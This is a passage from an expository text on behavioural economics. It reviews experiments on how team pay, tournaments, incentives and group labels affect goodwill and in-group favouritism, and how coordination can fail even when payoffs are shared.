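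Under Rotemberg's model of the workplace, we would not expect shared pay alone to create goodwill here, because one student's coins did not make the other's effort any more productive. The effect would not contradict the model if it came from the label or a sense of debt.

### A tournament and a raffle

Some of the ill will after a tournament could come from a dislike of having less, so Gioia ran an online comparison with 80 new participants. Half competed as before. The other half took part in a raffle, where the computer randomly picked one partner to earn £0.40 a coin and the other got nothing.

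Overall giving and contributions to the common pool did not differ significantly between the tournament and the raffle. But people were more envious and spiteful toward someone they had competed with, especially when the generous option would put that person ahead. This makes it less likely that unequal earnings caused the ill will in the original experiment. The study was small, with 24 people making dictator choices after each scheme.

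Tournament winners, by contrast, gave more in zero-sum games than raffle winners did, and in the original experiment they gave more than students with individual pay. Gioia suggests that they wanted to make up for the loser's bad outcome. So a tournament may make people resent a rival who is about to overtake them, but also make winners more willing to give up money for the loser. Averaging over all participants could hide both effects.

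Gioia did not run a similar control for team pay. She could have had pairs share money they got by luck, which would have linked their payoffs without giving either person a reason to feel indebted for the other's work.

### Generosity after dealing with other people

Competition may also affect how people treat someone who was never their rival. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, describe an experiment by Herrmann and Orzen with 116 British students. Some took part in a contest, spending money to improve their chances of a prize, while others faced the same incentives in a task they did alone. All then played a prisoner's dilemma with someone new, and those who had been in the contest cooperated less. Herrmann and Orzen suggest that some people cannot immediately turn off a sense of rivalry. This is a loss of goodwill toward people in general,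 which needn't involve a grudge against the rival.

Carpenter compared the types of preference people showed before and after they dealt with each other. Participants first made 24 choices about money for themselves and a stranger. Most then played a game for ten rounds, while a control group skipped this stage. Finally, everyone made eight more choices about dividing tokens.

In one game, four buyers bid against each other for a single seller's good, which was worth 10 to each buyer. The average bid rose from 7.6 in the first round to 9.7 in the last, leaving the winning buyer with almost no profit. In another, the same two people played the ultimatum game with each other in every round. Carpenter expected the market to make people more selfish and the repeated bargaining to make them less selfish.

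Of the 20 people from the market with usable results, six changed from a cooperative type to a selfish one, and two changed the other way. Among 19 people who had bargained repeatedly with one partner, six became more cooperative and two became more selfish.

Carpenter reports that both changes are statistically significant (p = 0.03). But if people were equally likely to change in either direction, at least six of eight would change in the expected direction about 14% of the time. His figure appears to leave out the probability of exactly six. Nearly half the people in the control group also changed type between the two measurements, which suggests that the measures were noisy. His regressions, which compare each group with people who bargained with a new partner every round, support the market result but not the repeated bargaining result. The study therefore provides some evidence that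 competition reduces goodwill, but little that dealing with the same person increases it.

### Teams outside the laboratory

Real teammates see each other again, which makes team pay more powerful but its effects harder to interpret. *Letting Down the Team* reports two field experiments in which people did not choose their own teams. In one, they worked as if a dollar for their teammate were worth two-thirds of a dollar for themselves, and in the other, as if it were worth two dollars. Either weight would be more than enough to make someone give in the donation game.

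These weights come from people's effort while team pay was in force. The paper attributes them to social effects, which could include affection as well as fear of a teammate's disapproval. A person who works hard to avoid annoying his teammate acts as if he cared about her earnings, but he might stop if they never met again.

Burks, Carpenter and Goette studied people who had worked under a pay scheme for longer. They had 139 Swiss and 113 American bicycle messengers play a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moved first. Messengers whose firms paid by performance cooperated less than those who earned an hourly wage or belonged to a cooperative.

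Less cooperative people may prefer performance pay to begin with. The researchers tried to account for this by relying on two circumstances: in Switzerland, the type of firm depended on location, and in the United States, new messengers had to start at firms that paid by performance. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes report that, in a sample chosen to limit the problem, messengers who had worked for performance pay were 12–15% more likely to defect after the first player had cooperated. The game had nothing to do with deliveries, so their behaviour at work seems to have carried over to another setting.

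Studies of fishing crews show a similar pattern. Carpenter and Seki found that Japanese shrimp fishers who contributed more in a public good game were more likely to belong to cooperatives that shared costs and catches among many boats. In north-eastern Brazil, people who fished at sea in large crews were more generous in three different games than people who fished alone on inland waters. Gioia also cites Jang and Lynham, who found positive spillovers from team incentives among fishers.

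Fishers who like to cooperate may look for crews that share their catch, in which case the generosity came before the sharing. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes cite the Japanese and Brazilian studies to show that behaviour in laboratory games matches behaviour elsewhere, which could be true whichever came first. But the order matters when using the studies as evidence that shared incentives make people care about each other.

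People have less choice about the society they are born into. In experiments across 15 small-scale societies, the amount people offered in the ultimatum game was strongly associated with how they made their living, which ranged from hunting in large cooperative teams to clearing forest plots alone. But these societies also differ in many other ways, and a selfish person may make a generous offer because she expects others to reject a low one.

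### When incentives crowd out goodwill

The messenger study compares performance pay mostly with hourly wages, which give one messenger no stake in another's earnings. Its results may therefore have less to do with shared incentives than with what economists call *crowding out*, in which individual incentives weaken goodwill.

Suppose Ana contributes to a project partly because it benefits her and partly out of goodwill. If a bonus doesn't change her goodwill, it should raise her contribution by as much as it would raise a selfish person's. A smaller increase means the bonus has reduced her goodwill, or *crowded it out*, and a larger increase means the bonus has strengthened it, or *crowded it in*.

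An experiment by Irlenbusch and Ruchala with 192 German students shows how this can happen inside a team. The students contributed to a joint project, and in some versions the highest contributor received a bonus, so the students also competed with one another. The table shows the average contribution and what a group of selfish people would have contributed.

| Bonus | Selfish contribution | Actual contribution | Difference |
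|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 37.0 | 12.0 |
| 12 | 30 | 38.3 | 8.3 |
| 60 | 50 | 53.1 | 3.1 |

The large bonus increased contributions considerably, but the part of the contribution that self-interest can't explain fell by about three-quarters. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes estimate that about a fifth of it would have disappeared even with the smallest bonus, and that the rest shrank as the bonus grew.

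A review of 50 economic experiments, with more than 26,000 participants from 36 countries, examined how incentives affect social preferences. It defines "social preferences" broadly, to include moral commitments, the pleasure of giving and concern for another's payoff. The review gives four possible explanations for crowding out, and some experiments fit more than one.

The most common explanation, which fits 49% of the experiments, is that an incentive changes what kind of situation people think they are in. When six day-care centres in Haifa began fining parents who arrived late, lateness doubled and stayed high even after the centres dropped the fine. Parents may have come to see lateness as something they could buy.

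An incentive can also reveal something unwelcome about the person who imposes it, an explanation that fits 29%. In an experiment by Fehr and Rockenbach, investors sent money to trustees, who received three times the amount and could return some of it. Investors could threaten to fine trustees who returned too little. Trustees returned more to investors who chose not to threaten a fine, and these investors earned 50% more than those who did.

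In 25% of the experiments, people may have been resisting control. Falk and Kosfeld let employers either demand a minimum amount of work or leave the amount to the worker. Workers did less for employers who demanded a minimum, and most of them said they took the demand as a sign of distrust.

The remaining explanation, which fits 18%, concerns how people learn what to value. Hwang and Bowles modelled a population in which people tend to adopt values that seem common. If Ben helps Ana with nothing to gain, others can see that he is generous, but if he gets a bonus for it, they may think he did it for the money. Generous people then seem rarer than they are, and fewer people copy them. Team pay could have the same effect because it also makes kindness harder to see.

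### After the incentive ends

Some of these experiments also measured contributions after the incentive or rule was removed, and the results look very different from Gioia's. Falkinger and colleagues rewarded Swiss students for contributing to a public good and penalised them for shirking. After this scheme ended, the students contributed 26% less than students who had never experienced it. Reeson and Tisdell required Australian students to contribute a minimum amount for four rounds. When they lifted the requirement, contributions were 20% lower than before it began.

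One possible reason for the difference is that these schemes rewarded or required the same act that the experimenters later measured. People who have earned money for contributing may see it as something to do for money. Gioia's students earned money for identifying coins, not for being kind to their partners.

This explanation also fits the results of *Crowding-out the in-group bias* (Hargreaves Heap, Levi and Ramalingam, 2020). The researchers paid people to favour members of their own group in a dictator game. The payments didn't increase favouritism, because they crowded out the favouritism people had already shown. The explanation fits the messengers less well, because no one had paid them for anything resembling a prisoner's dilemma.

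Even when behaviour lasts beyond an incentive, it may not reflect a permanent change in what people want. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes both eat more pasta since moving to Italy. They may have come to like it more, or they may be following local custom, and what they ate after going home could show which. They compare acquiring values to picking up an accent, and doubt that an experiment lasting a few hours can reveal much about how it happens. That doubt applies to Gioia's experiment, which tests only the first few minutes after people leave a team.

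### When incentives strengthen goodwill

About 31% of the experiments in the review showed crowding in. In one of them, Cárdenas had rural Colombians play a game about using a shared natural resource. They took 44% less than selfish people would have when there was no fine for overuse, and 55% less than selfish people would have with the same fine when there was a small one. A larger fine made almost no further difference. Cárdenas concluded that the fine worked mainly by reminding people that the resource belonged to everyone.

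An incentive can also protect people who want to cooperate but don't want others to take advantage of them. Students at Hokkaido University contributed more to a public good when they knew the other players would be punished for not contributing, even though they faced no punishment themselves. Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts something similar, because someone who dislikes inequality will give only if she is confident the other person will too. In such cases the incentive may leave people's preferences unchanged and only make it safer to act on them.

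Bowles and Polanía-Reyes also count repeated dealings as an incentive that can strengthen goodwill. In an experiment by Gächter and Falk with 116 Austrian students, employers offered a wage and workers then chose how hard to work. Workers put in more effort when they kept the same employer than when they had a new one each round. But some of those who had repaid good wages with hard work were only imitating people who cared about fairness, and did as little as they could in the last round, when they had no future wages to protect.

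## Common fate, group labels and expected reciprocity

In Gioia's study, teammates shared their earnings, and the instructions also called them teammates. Members of real teams usually share an outcome and a name, and they expect help from one another. Any of these could explain why people favour their own group, and psychologists have been trying for decades to separate their effects.

### Shared and opposed goals

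In 1949 the psychologist Morton Deutsch published a theory in which the shared outcome matters most. He called people's goals positively interdependent when each person can succeed only if the others do, and negatively interdependent when each can succeed only if the others fail. Team pay creates mild positive interdependence, and the packing tournament creates negative interdependence.

Deutsch described three effects of positive interdependence. *Substitutability* means that one person's action can replace another's. If Ben has already taped a box, Ana doesn't have to. *Positive cathexis* is an attachment to things outside oneself. Ana is glad of Ben's work because it brings her closer to her goal, and she comes to like Ben as well. *Inducibility* is openness to influence, so when Ben suggests a better way to stack the boxes, she tries it. If they were competing in a tournament, his boxes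 wouldn't bring her closer to her goal, she would dislike seeing them pile up, and she would ignore his advice.

Only the second effect concerns what Ana wants, since a selfish Ana would also show the other two. Even her liking for Ben might depend only on his fast packing being useful to her, and she might lose interest in him when the scheme ends.

Muzafer Sherif and colleagues studied shared and opposed goals at a summer camp in 1954. They took 22 boys, aged about 11, to Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma and divided them into two groups, which named themselves the Eagles and the Rattlers. For about a week, each group camped and swam without meeting the other. The researchers then held a tournament of baseball, tug-of-war and other contests, with prizes only for the winning group. The groups burned each other's flags and raided each other's cabins.

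In the last stage, the researchers first brought the groups together for meals and films, which did little to reduce the hostility. They then arranged problems that neither group could easily solve alone, such as a failed water supply and a truck that wouldn't start. After several of these problems, the hostility died down.

The researchers also asked the boys to name their friends. After the tournament, more than nine in ten of the friends they named were in their own group. After the joint tasks, about a third of the Rattlers' choices and a quarter of the Eagles' were from the other group. In another test, the boys gathered scattered beans and then estimated from a projected picture how many each boy had found. The picture always showed the same number of beans, but the boys gave higher estimates for members of their own group.

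*Moderators of Intergroup Discrimination* (2016), a review by Pechar and Kranton, treats Robbers Cave as the starting point for later research on prejudice between groups. But Robbers Cave has serious gaps as evidence about shared incentives, because Sherif had no comparison camp without a tournament and the boys had known their own group longer than the other. Naming a friend also takes no sacrifice, so the boys' answers don't show what they would have given up to help a groupmate or hurt a rival.

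In her 2018 history *The Lost Boys*, Gina Perry argues that the camp staff encouraged the hostility. She also describes a camp that Sherif had abandoned a year earlier. The boys there had made friends before he divided them, and they came to suspect the staff instead of turning on each other. If her account is right, a tournament doesn't easily make people resent someone they already like.

### Labels without a shared outcome

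Jaap Rabbie and Murray Horwitz looked for the smallest thing that would make people favour their own group. In an experiment published in 1969, they divided Dutch teenagers who didn't know each other into a green group and a blue group. In some sessions, a coin toss or another method decided which group received transistor radios and which got nothing. Teenagers who had won or lost together then rated their own group more favourably than the other. In sessions without radios, the colours alone had no clear effect on the ratings.

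This supports Deutsch in one respect. A single shared win or loss, which nobody had worked for, was enough to affect how people saw each other. Nobody could earn another radio by praising their companions. But praise required no sacrifice, and Rabbie and Horwitz did not test whether the winners would have given anything up for one another.

Henri Tajfel and colleagues reported in 1971 that people favour their own group even without a common fate. *Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, describes the method. Participants aged 14 and 15 guessed the number of dots on a screen or chose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky. The experimenters then assigned them to groups at random, but told each participant privately that his answers had determined his group. Nobody knew who else was in his group. Each participant then divided money between others, knowing only which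 group they were in. Psychologists call groups like these *minimal groups*.

In one kind of task, a boy chose from a row of paired amounts, one for a member of his own group (the insider) and one for a member of the other group (the outsider). At one end, the insider got 7 and the outsider got 1. In the middle, both got 13, and at the far end the insider got 19 and the outsider 25. Each step along the row added 1 for the insider and 2 for the outsider. A boy who cared about insiders and was indifferent to outsiders should have chosen 19 and 25. He would choose 7 and 1 only if he put a negative weight on the outsider's payoff more than half the size of his positive weight on the insider's, or if he wanted his own side to be ahead.

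Participants consistently favoured their own group, and sometimes gave its members less in order to keep them ahead of the other group. Tajfel concluded that dividing people into groups is enough to produce discrimination.

The effect has held up fairly well since. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues report that Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup found favouritism in all 20 countries they studied in 2025, though its size varied. In an earlier comparison, Americans showed more favouritism than Japanese participants. Pechar and Kranton's review found that giving group members a sense of common fate increases discrimination. So a shared outcome isn't necessary for favouritism, but it adds to the effect of a group label.

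These choices still do not show an other-regarding preference in the sense used here, because the boys were dividing money between other people. None of them had to give up any of his own money to favour a member of his group.

### Expecting favours from one's own group

Rabbie objected that Tajfel's participants did have a financial interest in one another. Each participant's earnings came from what the others allocated to him. A boy in the Klee group who expected the other members to favor him might have felt that he should favor them in return.

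Rabbie, Schot and Visser tested this in 1989 by letting some people receive money only from members of their own group, and others only from members of the other group. Those who depended on the other group favoured it over their own. This is hard to explain if people simply value whoever shares their label.

But favouring the people one depends on makes no strategic sense here. The choices are secret, so a boy who gives more to the Klee group can't make its members give more to him. Karp, Jin and colleagues (1993), in *Raising the Minimum in the Minimal Group Paradigm*, suggest that participants mistakenly act as if their giving could influence what they receive. In their repeat of the experiment, the favouritism disappeared among people whose own rewards did not depend on anyone else's decisions. In follow-up work, it appeared only among people who felt they had some control over what others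 would give them.

Removing this dependence may also have removed any feeling of being in a group. Toshio Yamagishi, one of Karp's co-authors, and his colleagues later used a method that leaves payoffs unchanged and varies only what people know.

The method tests Yamagishi's theory of *bounded generalized reciprocity*. On this theory, people expect a favour to one group member to be returned by another, and expect those who refuse favours to get a bad reputation. They do favours within the group by default because refusing can be a serious mistake. Suppose Ana gives up 1 point to do a favour, but would lose 10 points in future favours if she became known as selfish. She should do the favour whenever she thinks there is more than a 10% chance that someone is keeping track.

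Suppose Ana and Ben are both in the Klee group and play a prisoner's dilemma once. In one version, each knows the other's group. In the other, Ana knows Ben's group but he doesn't know hers, and she knows this. If she favours Ben because she values the welfare of Klee members, she should favour him equally in both versions. If she favours him because she expects group members to favour her in return, she should do so only in the first version, since in the second he has no reason to treat her as a fellow member.

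Jin and Yamagishi (1997), in *Group heuristics in social dilemma*, ran this experiment with 78 people. Participants cooperated more with members of their own group only when the partner also knew that they were in the same group.

In 2000 Yamagishi and Toko Kiyonari removed the need to rely on the group in another way, by having participants move first in a prisoner's dilemma with a partner who would see their choice before responding. First movers cooperated about equally with partners from the two groups. They could give the partner a direct reason to cooperate, whichever group the partner came from.

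### What men and women did

*Social exchange and solidarity* (Yamagishi and Mifune, 2009) gives more detailed figures from an experiment with 133 Japanese students in same-sex groups. Each student had 100 yen per round and could give any part of it to a partner, who received double the amount given. A person with a fixed regard weight would therefore give if the weight was above 1/2. The students played six rounds with different partners and did not learn the results until the end.

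In two rounds, students did not know their partner's group, which gave a baseline for each student. The table shows how much expected and actual gifts differed from that baseline when both partners knew each other's group.

| Yen, compared with an unknown partner | Own group | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| Men expected to receive | +12.8 | −4.7 |
| Men gave | +14.3 | +1.6 |
| Women expected to receive | +12.2 | −2.9 |
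| Women gave | +10.2 | +0.2 |

When the partner didn't know the student's group, men and women expected about the same from partners in either group. Women then gave the same to both groups, as Yamagishi's theory predicts, but men still gave more to their own. The difference was moderate (d = 0.46, where d is the difference between averages in standard deviations), compared with 0.68 when both players knew each other's group.

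This is the best evidence in these experiments that a label alone can produce goodwill. The men were making anonymous decisions about their own money, and they no longer expected better treatment from their own side. Yamagishi and Mifune had predicted the result from the idea that men evolved to form coalitions against other men. They suggest that earlier studies did not find it because the groups included both sexes. But this is one experiment with 68 men in the analysis, and habit could explain the result just as well as goodwill.

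The students showed no sign of spite toward the other group. Neither men nor women gave its members significantly less than they gave people whose group they didn't know. Students who gave more to their own group also tended to give more to the other one, though among men this correlation was negligible when both players knew each other's group. If love of one's own group came with hatred of the other, students who gave more to their own group should have given less to the other.

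### Reputation or return

The expectation behind group favouritism may be about something other than the partner's next move. In *Adaptive foundation of group-based reciprocity*, 89 people moved second in a prisoner's dilemma, after a partner who had cooperated fully. They already knew the partner's choice, and a selfish person would have kept everything. They still favoured their own group, but only when the first player knew that they belonged to it.

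Yamagishi and Mifune report the same pattern in a dictator game, where the recipient can't return anything. People seem to be protecting their standing as group members, even when nobody can punish them for losing it. This looks like a learned rule, like tipping in foreign restaurants. Unlike goodwill, it can stop affecting behavior when the other person doesn't know it applies.

Some evidence counts against tying this rule so closely to groups. Romano, Balliet and colleagues (2017), in *Parochial trust and cooperation across 17 societies*, found that people cooperated more with both their own group and outsiders when their reputation was at stake. If people guarded their reputation mainly within their own group, this should have made little difference to how they treated outsiders. In everyday life, an outsider can also be a future partner, or can talk to one.

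### The average effect

*In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) combined the results of experiments in which helping required a personal sacrifice. Overall, people cooperated more with their own group than with others (d = 0.32). The table converts the averages into the chance that a random person dealing with a member of their own group is more cooperative than a random person dealing with an outsider, assuming that cooperation follows a bell curve. With no favouritism, this chance would be 50%.

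| Situation | Average d | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | 0.32 | 59% |
| No mutual dependence, such as dictator games | 0.19 | 55% |
| Mutual dependence, such as social dilemmas | 0.42 | 62% |

A group label produces a little favouritism when the other person can't do anything in return, and more than twice as much when each depends on the other. Favouritism was also stronger when both people knew they shared a group, and when they acted at the same time instead of in turn. All three differences fit Yamagishi's theory. Across the studies, people helped their own group more, rather than treating outsiders worse than they would treat anyone else.

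The remaining 0.19 could be goodwill, or it could come from people protecting their reputation in games where the recipient knew their group. These figures are also averages across different experiments, and dictator games differ from social dilemmas in other ways besides whether the players depend on each other.

### When cooperation is in everyone's interest

The theory also predicts favouritism in games where nobody gains by exploiting a cooperative partner. *Ingroup Favoritism and Outgroup Non-Cooperation in a Stag Hunt Coordination Game* (Imagawa and colleagues, 2026) tested this online with 287 people in Japan. If both players chose A, each got 200 yen. Anyone who chose B got 100 yen whatever their partner chose, and anyone who chose A alone got nothing. A selfish person should therefore choose A if the partner is more than 50% likely to choose it.

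The researchers told all participants that they belonged to the Klee group, whichever paintings they had preferred. The table shows how many chose A and how many expected their partner to choose it.

| Partner | Chose A | Expected A |
|---|---|---|
| Same group | 78% | 81% |
| Unknown | 71% | 71% |
| Other group | 66% | 67% |

Imagawa and colleagues found that people who expected more cooperation from their own group than from the other were much more likely to favour that group in the game. They also measured how participants divided money with members of each group, but differences in this generosity did not predict favouritism in the game.

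However, the game isn't a very sensitive test of goodwill. A player who puts weight α on the partner's payoff should choose A when the partner's chance of choosing A is above 1/(2(1 + α)). A weight of 1/3, enough to make someone donate in the donation game, lowers the required chance only from 50% to 37.5%. Someone who thinks the partner is 70% likely to choose A would choose A with or without goodwill.

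The researchers also asked people about their expectations only after they had chosen, so some may have been justifying their choices. People cooperated less with outsiders than with unknown partners, which was surprising because earlier studies had rarely found this. Imagawa and colleagues say the result may be due to chance.

### A change of preference or a rule of thumb

Economists disagree about whether to count favouritism as a preference. Yan Chen and Sherry Xin Li (2009) argued that it is one. They divided students into groups by their taste in paintings and had them play a series of games in which one person could reward or punish another's choice. They then estimated a utility function of the form

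U = (1 − w) × own payoff + w × other's payoff,

with one value of w for people who are ahead and another for people who are behind.

For people who were ahead, w was 0.323 toward an outsider and 0.474 toward a member of their own group. For people who were behind, w was −0.112 toward an outsider and almost zero toward a member of their own group. Chen and Li describe these differences as 47% more charity and 93% less envy.

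In a donation game with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, a person with these preferences returns a gift if their w when ahead is above 1/3. At the average values of w, people would return a gift from a member of their own group but narrowly refuse to return one from an outsider. If the benefit is 3, the threshold falls to 1/4 and they would return gifts from both. The group label changes what people do only when their w is already close to the threshold.

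Francesco Guala and Antonio Filippin (2017) argued that people use the group label as a rule of thumb. Someone dividing money between strangers has little information about them, and group membership offers one simple way to decide. A person who puts a stable weight on each group's payoff should choose the same way whenever the payoffs are the same. But in their experiments, the influence of group membership depended on how they presented the choice.

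The experiments that vary what people know about each other's group membership also favour Guala and Filippin's view. If joining the Klee group made Ana care more about its members, she should care more about Ben whether or not he knows she has joined. Chen and Li's estimates can't settle the matter, because a person who follows a rule of helping fellow members makes the same choices as one with a higher w.

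Chen and Li could reply that regard is often conditional. In Levine's model, Ana cares more about people who seem to care about others. She might also feel warmer toward a fellow member who knowingly helped her as a member of the group than toward someone who would have treated her the same whatever her group. That would explain the second movers who favoured only partners aware of their membership, but not the same result in a dictator game, where the recipient has done nothing for her. In either case, Ana's regard would depend on how she thinks a person treats her, and the group label would only be a clue to that treatment.

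### Groups whose members know each other

Minimal groups leave out most of what happens in a real team. Makimura and Yamagishi (2003), in *On-going group interactions, ingroup favoritism, and reward allocation experiment*, repeated the experiment by Karp and colleagues with groups whose members had interacted with each other. This time, people favoured their own group even when their own rewards did not depend on anyone else's decisions.

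Participants said they wanted their fellow members to do well, but did not say they wanted to widen the gap between the groups. When they explained themselves in their own words, they mentioned personal ties and liking for particular people more than attachment to the group. Makimura and Yamagishi point out that neither Tajfel's account nor expected reciprocity predicts this. The result does not show that shared payoffs created the liking, because people can become friends just by spending time together. Self-reports are also weaker evidence than a costly choice, and the participants were again dividing rewards between other people.

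De Dreu, Gross and Romano (2023), in *Group Formation and the Evolution of Human Social Organization*, suggest how such ties could form. They argue that strangers begin to help each other when their interests align, that helping leads to more helping, and that people identify with the group as a result. On this view, feeling part of a team is more likely to result from cooperation than to cause it.

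In a model by Frans van Winden and colleagues, Ana's regard for Ben changes with experience. It rises when she gains more from his help than she loses by helping, and falls when she gains less. In this model, α comes from the relationship itself, unlike in the fixed utility functions.

In a simple version, Ana starts with no regard for Ben. Each round, she keeps 80% of her existing regard and adds 0.1 if they have helped each other. If they help each other every round, her regard weight would be 0.1 after one round, 0.18 after two and 0.34 after five. By then, she would be willing to give in the donation game even with nothing to gain. If they kept helping each other, her weight would approach 0.5.

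If they then stop dealing with each other and nothing adds to her regard, the weight she places on Ben falls from 0.5 to 0.4 after one round and to 0.32 after two, just below the level at which she would give. An experimenter who offered her an anonymous choice right after the relationship ended would find real goodwill toward Ben. After a two-round wait, she would keep the money.

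## Why agents with the same payoff can still fail to cooperate

Team pay, a stake or affection can each give Ana a reason to want Ben to do well, but two people can want the same outcome and still miss it. The plumber and the homeowner gain only if they pick the same half of the day, and they may pick different halves. Sometimes people's interests are less closely aligned than they look, and more goodwill would help, but it makes no difference when their interests match exactly.

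### Free-riding in teams

Suppose Ana works in a team of n people who split a pot equally. An hour of her work takes effort worth 1 to her and adds 3 to the pot, of which she gets back 3/n. In a team of two she gets back 1.5, and in a team of three she gets back 1 and breaks even. In a team of four she gets back only 0.75, so a selfish Ana stops working. In a team of ten, each member would end up with 2 if everyone worked and with nothing if nobody did, but a member who stayed idle while the other nine worked, which economists call *free-riding*, would get 2.7.

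Everyone in a team gains when the pot grows, but their incentives are only partly aligned. In a team of ten, Ana bears all of her effort and receives a tenth of what it produces. She could still choose to work if she cared enough about her teammates. If her effort produces three times what she gives up, she works in a team of four when she values each teammate's payoff at more than 1/9 as much as her own, and in a team of ten when she values it at more than 0.26 as much. A weight of 1/3 is enough for a team of any size.

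But she has to care about all her teammates. If she cares only about Ben, she has to value his payoff 2.33 times as much as her own before she will work in a team of ten, because he receives just 0.3 of the 3 she produces. Teammates who expect to keep working together can also respond to someone who stops working by stopping too, as in the repeated donation game.

### Doubts about the other person

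In a stag hunt, nobody gains by letting the other person down. *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) traces the game to an example that Rousseau used in 1755 to discuss the origins of the social contract. Suppose Ana and Ben each get 4 if they hunt a stag together, 3 for hunting hare, and nothing for hunting stag alone.

If Ana thinks Ben will join her with probability p, hunting the stag gives her 4p on average, which is at least as good as hunting hare only if p is at least 3/4. If each thinks the other is only 70% likely to come, both hunt hare, and seeing the other do so seems to justify each one's doubt.

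Goodwill helps here, as it would in the stag hunt that Imagawa and colleagues ran online. If a player gives the other's payoff a third as much weight as their own, they need only a 56% chance that the other will cooperate, instead of 75%, for cooperating to be worthwhile.

Suppose they also agree to share whatever they catch. Two stag hunters still get 4 each and two hare hunters still get 3 each, but if only one of them goes after the stag, they split a single hare and get 1.5 each. Ana should now hunt the stag if Ben is more than 37.5% likely to do so. Sharing makes trust easier, but Ana still needs it, because if she is sure that Ben will hunt hare, she does better by hunting hare herself.

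### When caring changes nothing

Once Ana and Ben share everything, they always receive the same material payoff. Call it π. If Ana puts a weight of α on Ben's payoff, her utility is

U = π + απ = (1 + α)π.

Caring about Ben multiplies all her payoffs by the same positive number, 1 + α. The choice with the highest expected π therefore also has the highest expected (1 + α)π, whatever she believes about him, so she chooses exactly as she would if she were selfish. With a weight of 1/2, the payoffs of 4, 3 and 1.5 in the shared hunt become utilities of 6, 4.5 and 2.25, but hunting the stag is still her better choice only if she thinks Ben is more than 37.5% likely to hunt it too.

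The other utility functions give the same answer. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, Ana dislikes gaps between the two payoffs, but the payoffs here are always equal, so her utility is π. In Charness and Rabin's, the smallest payoff is π and the total is 2π, so her utility is again a multiple of π. If Ana and Ben care about each other's happiness with weights a and d, her utility is (1 + a)π/(1 − ad), which ranks the outcomes in the same order as π as long as a is above −1 and ad is below 1.

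When payoffs are identical, caring can't solve a coordination problem, and nobody can detect it from what people choose. Mild spite can't be detected either. If Ana puts a weight of −1/2 on Ben's payoff, she would give up 1 to take 3 from him after they stopped sharing, but while they share she makes the same choices as a devoted friend. Only a weight below −1 would make her want to ruin the hunt. Years of faultless teamwork under a common payoff are therefore no evidence of goodwill, and the removal test has to end the sharing to find any.

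People who care more may well try harder, but each then bears the burden of their own effort, so the payoffs are no longer identical.

Two people can also fail because they have several equally good ways to succeed. Crawford's example is two drivers who meet head-on. Each gets 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. If they have no convention and choose at random, they get past each other half the time. If the drivers were fond of each other, a crash would feel worse, but they still wouldn't know which way to steer.

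When two drivers meet at a crossroads, one has to go and the other has to stop. Crawford shows that if the drivers have no way to distinguish their roles, each ends up going half the time, and they succeed in half their meetings. With a traffic light they succeed in every meeting, because each can predict what the other will do, even though they want the same things as before. The light would work just as well if everyone stopped on green and went on red.

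### The minimum-effort experiments

The best-known experiments on this kind of failure come from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Crawford describes them in detail. Students at Texas A&M University each chose an effort from 1 to 7, without talking to one another. In dollars, each earned

0.60 + 0.20 × (the lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

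Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 while another chose 1 earned $0.10. After each round, the students learned the lowest effort and played again.

| Version | What happened |
|---|---|
| Groups of 14–16 | 72% chose 1 within ten rounds |
| Same groups, effort made free | 84% chose 7 at once, and 96% by the fifth round |
| Same groups, effort costly again | 84% chose 1 within five rounds |
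| Pairs who stayed together | 90% chose 7 within seven rounds |
| Pairs who changed every round | no clear trend |

Large groups of students quickly settled on the lowest-paying of the outcomes in which everyone chose the same effort. The students evidently understood the game, because nearly all chose an effort of 7 when effort was free.

The players' doubts about one another explain the result better. Suppose everyone chooses either 7 or 1. Compared with choosing 1, choosing 7 earns Ana $0.60 more if all the others choose 7 and $0.60 less if even one of them doesn't. She therefore needs at least a 50% chance that they all will for 7 to be worth choosing. If she has one partner, that partner must be at least 50% likely to choose 7. In a group of 15 whose members choose independently, each of the other 14 must be at least about 95% likely to choose it.

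Each player pays for their own effort in this game, so goodwill could make some difference. If Ana chose 1 while everyone else chose 7, she would deprive 14 people of $1.20 each. If she values each of their payoffs a third as much as her own, she needs only about a 9% chance that they will all choose 7 to prefer 7 to 1. But even a 9% chance requires each of them to be about 84% likely to choose 7, if they choose independently. If she knows that someone will choose 1, goodwill gives her no reason to choose more, because her extra effort would help nobody.

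The group coordinated when effort was free, and in that version everyone earned exactly the same amount, so identical payoffs don't make failure inevitable. Choosing 7 was safe there because it could never leave a student worse off. In the shared stag hunt the payoffs are also identical, but the best choice depends on what the other person does.

In a related experiment, each member of a group of nine earned more by choosing an effort level close to the group's median, and everyone earned more when the median was high. The groups settled on their first-round median within five or ten rounds, and the students had no way to agree on a better one. A group that began at 4 would therefore stay there, and each member would earn $1.00 per round instead of the $1.30 they would have earned at 7.

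### Talking and thinking as a team

Agents can try to solve this problem by talking. If Ben tells Ana that he will keep left, she can believe him because he gains nothing by misleading her, whereas in a tournament he might. Shared incentives therefore make honest messages easier to believe, which helps agents cooperate even when it isn't enough. But in a group of 15, one member's promise to choose 7 does little unless all the others make and keep the same promise.

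*Testing team reasoning* (2022) uses a game called Hi-Lo as an example of how people can sometimes coordinate without talking. Two players get 2 each if both choose Hi, 1 each if both choose Lo, and nothing if they choose differently. Hi seems the obvious choice, but it's surprisingly hard to derive. If Ana and Ben are playing, Ana should choose Hi if Ben is more than 1/3 likely to choose it. But Ben's choice depends in the same way on what he expects Ana to do, so the reasoning is circular. Caring about Ben doesn't help Ana decide, because their payoffs are always equal, and counting his along with hers only multiplies every payoff by the same factor.

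Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden proposed that people escape this circle through *team reasoning*. Ana asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" She compares the possible combinations of choices, finds that the two of them do best if both choose Hi, and so chooses Hi. Gold and Colman (2018) argue in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* that this is rational for someone who identifies with the group.

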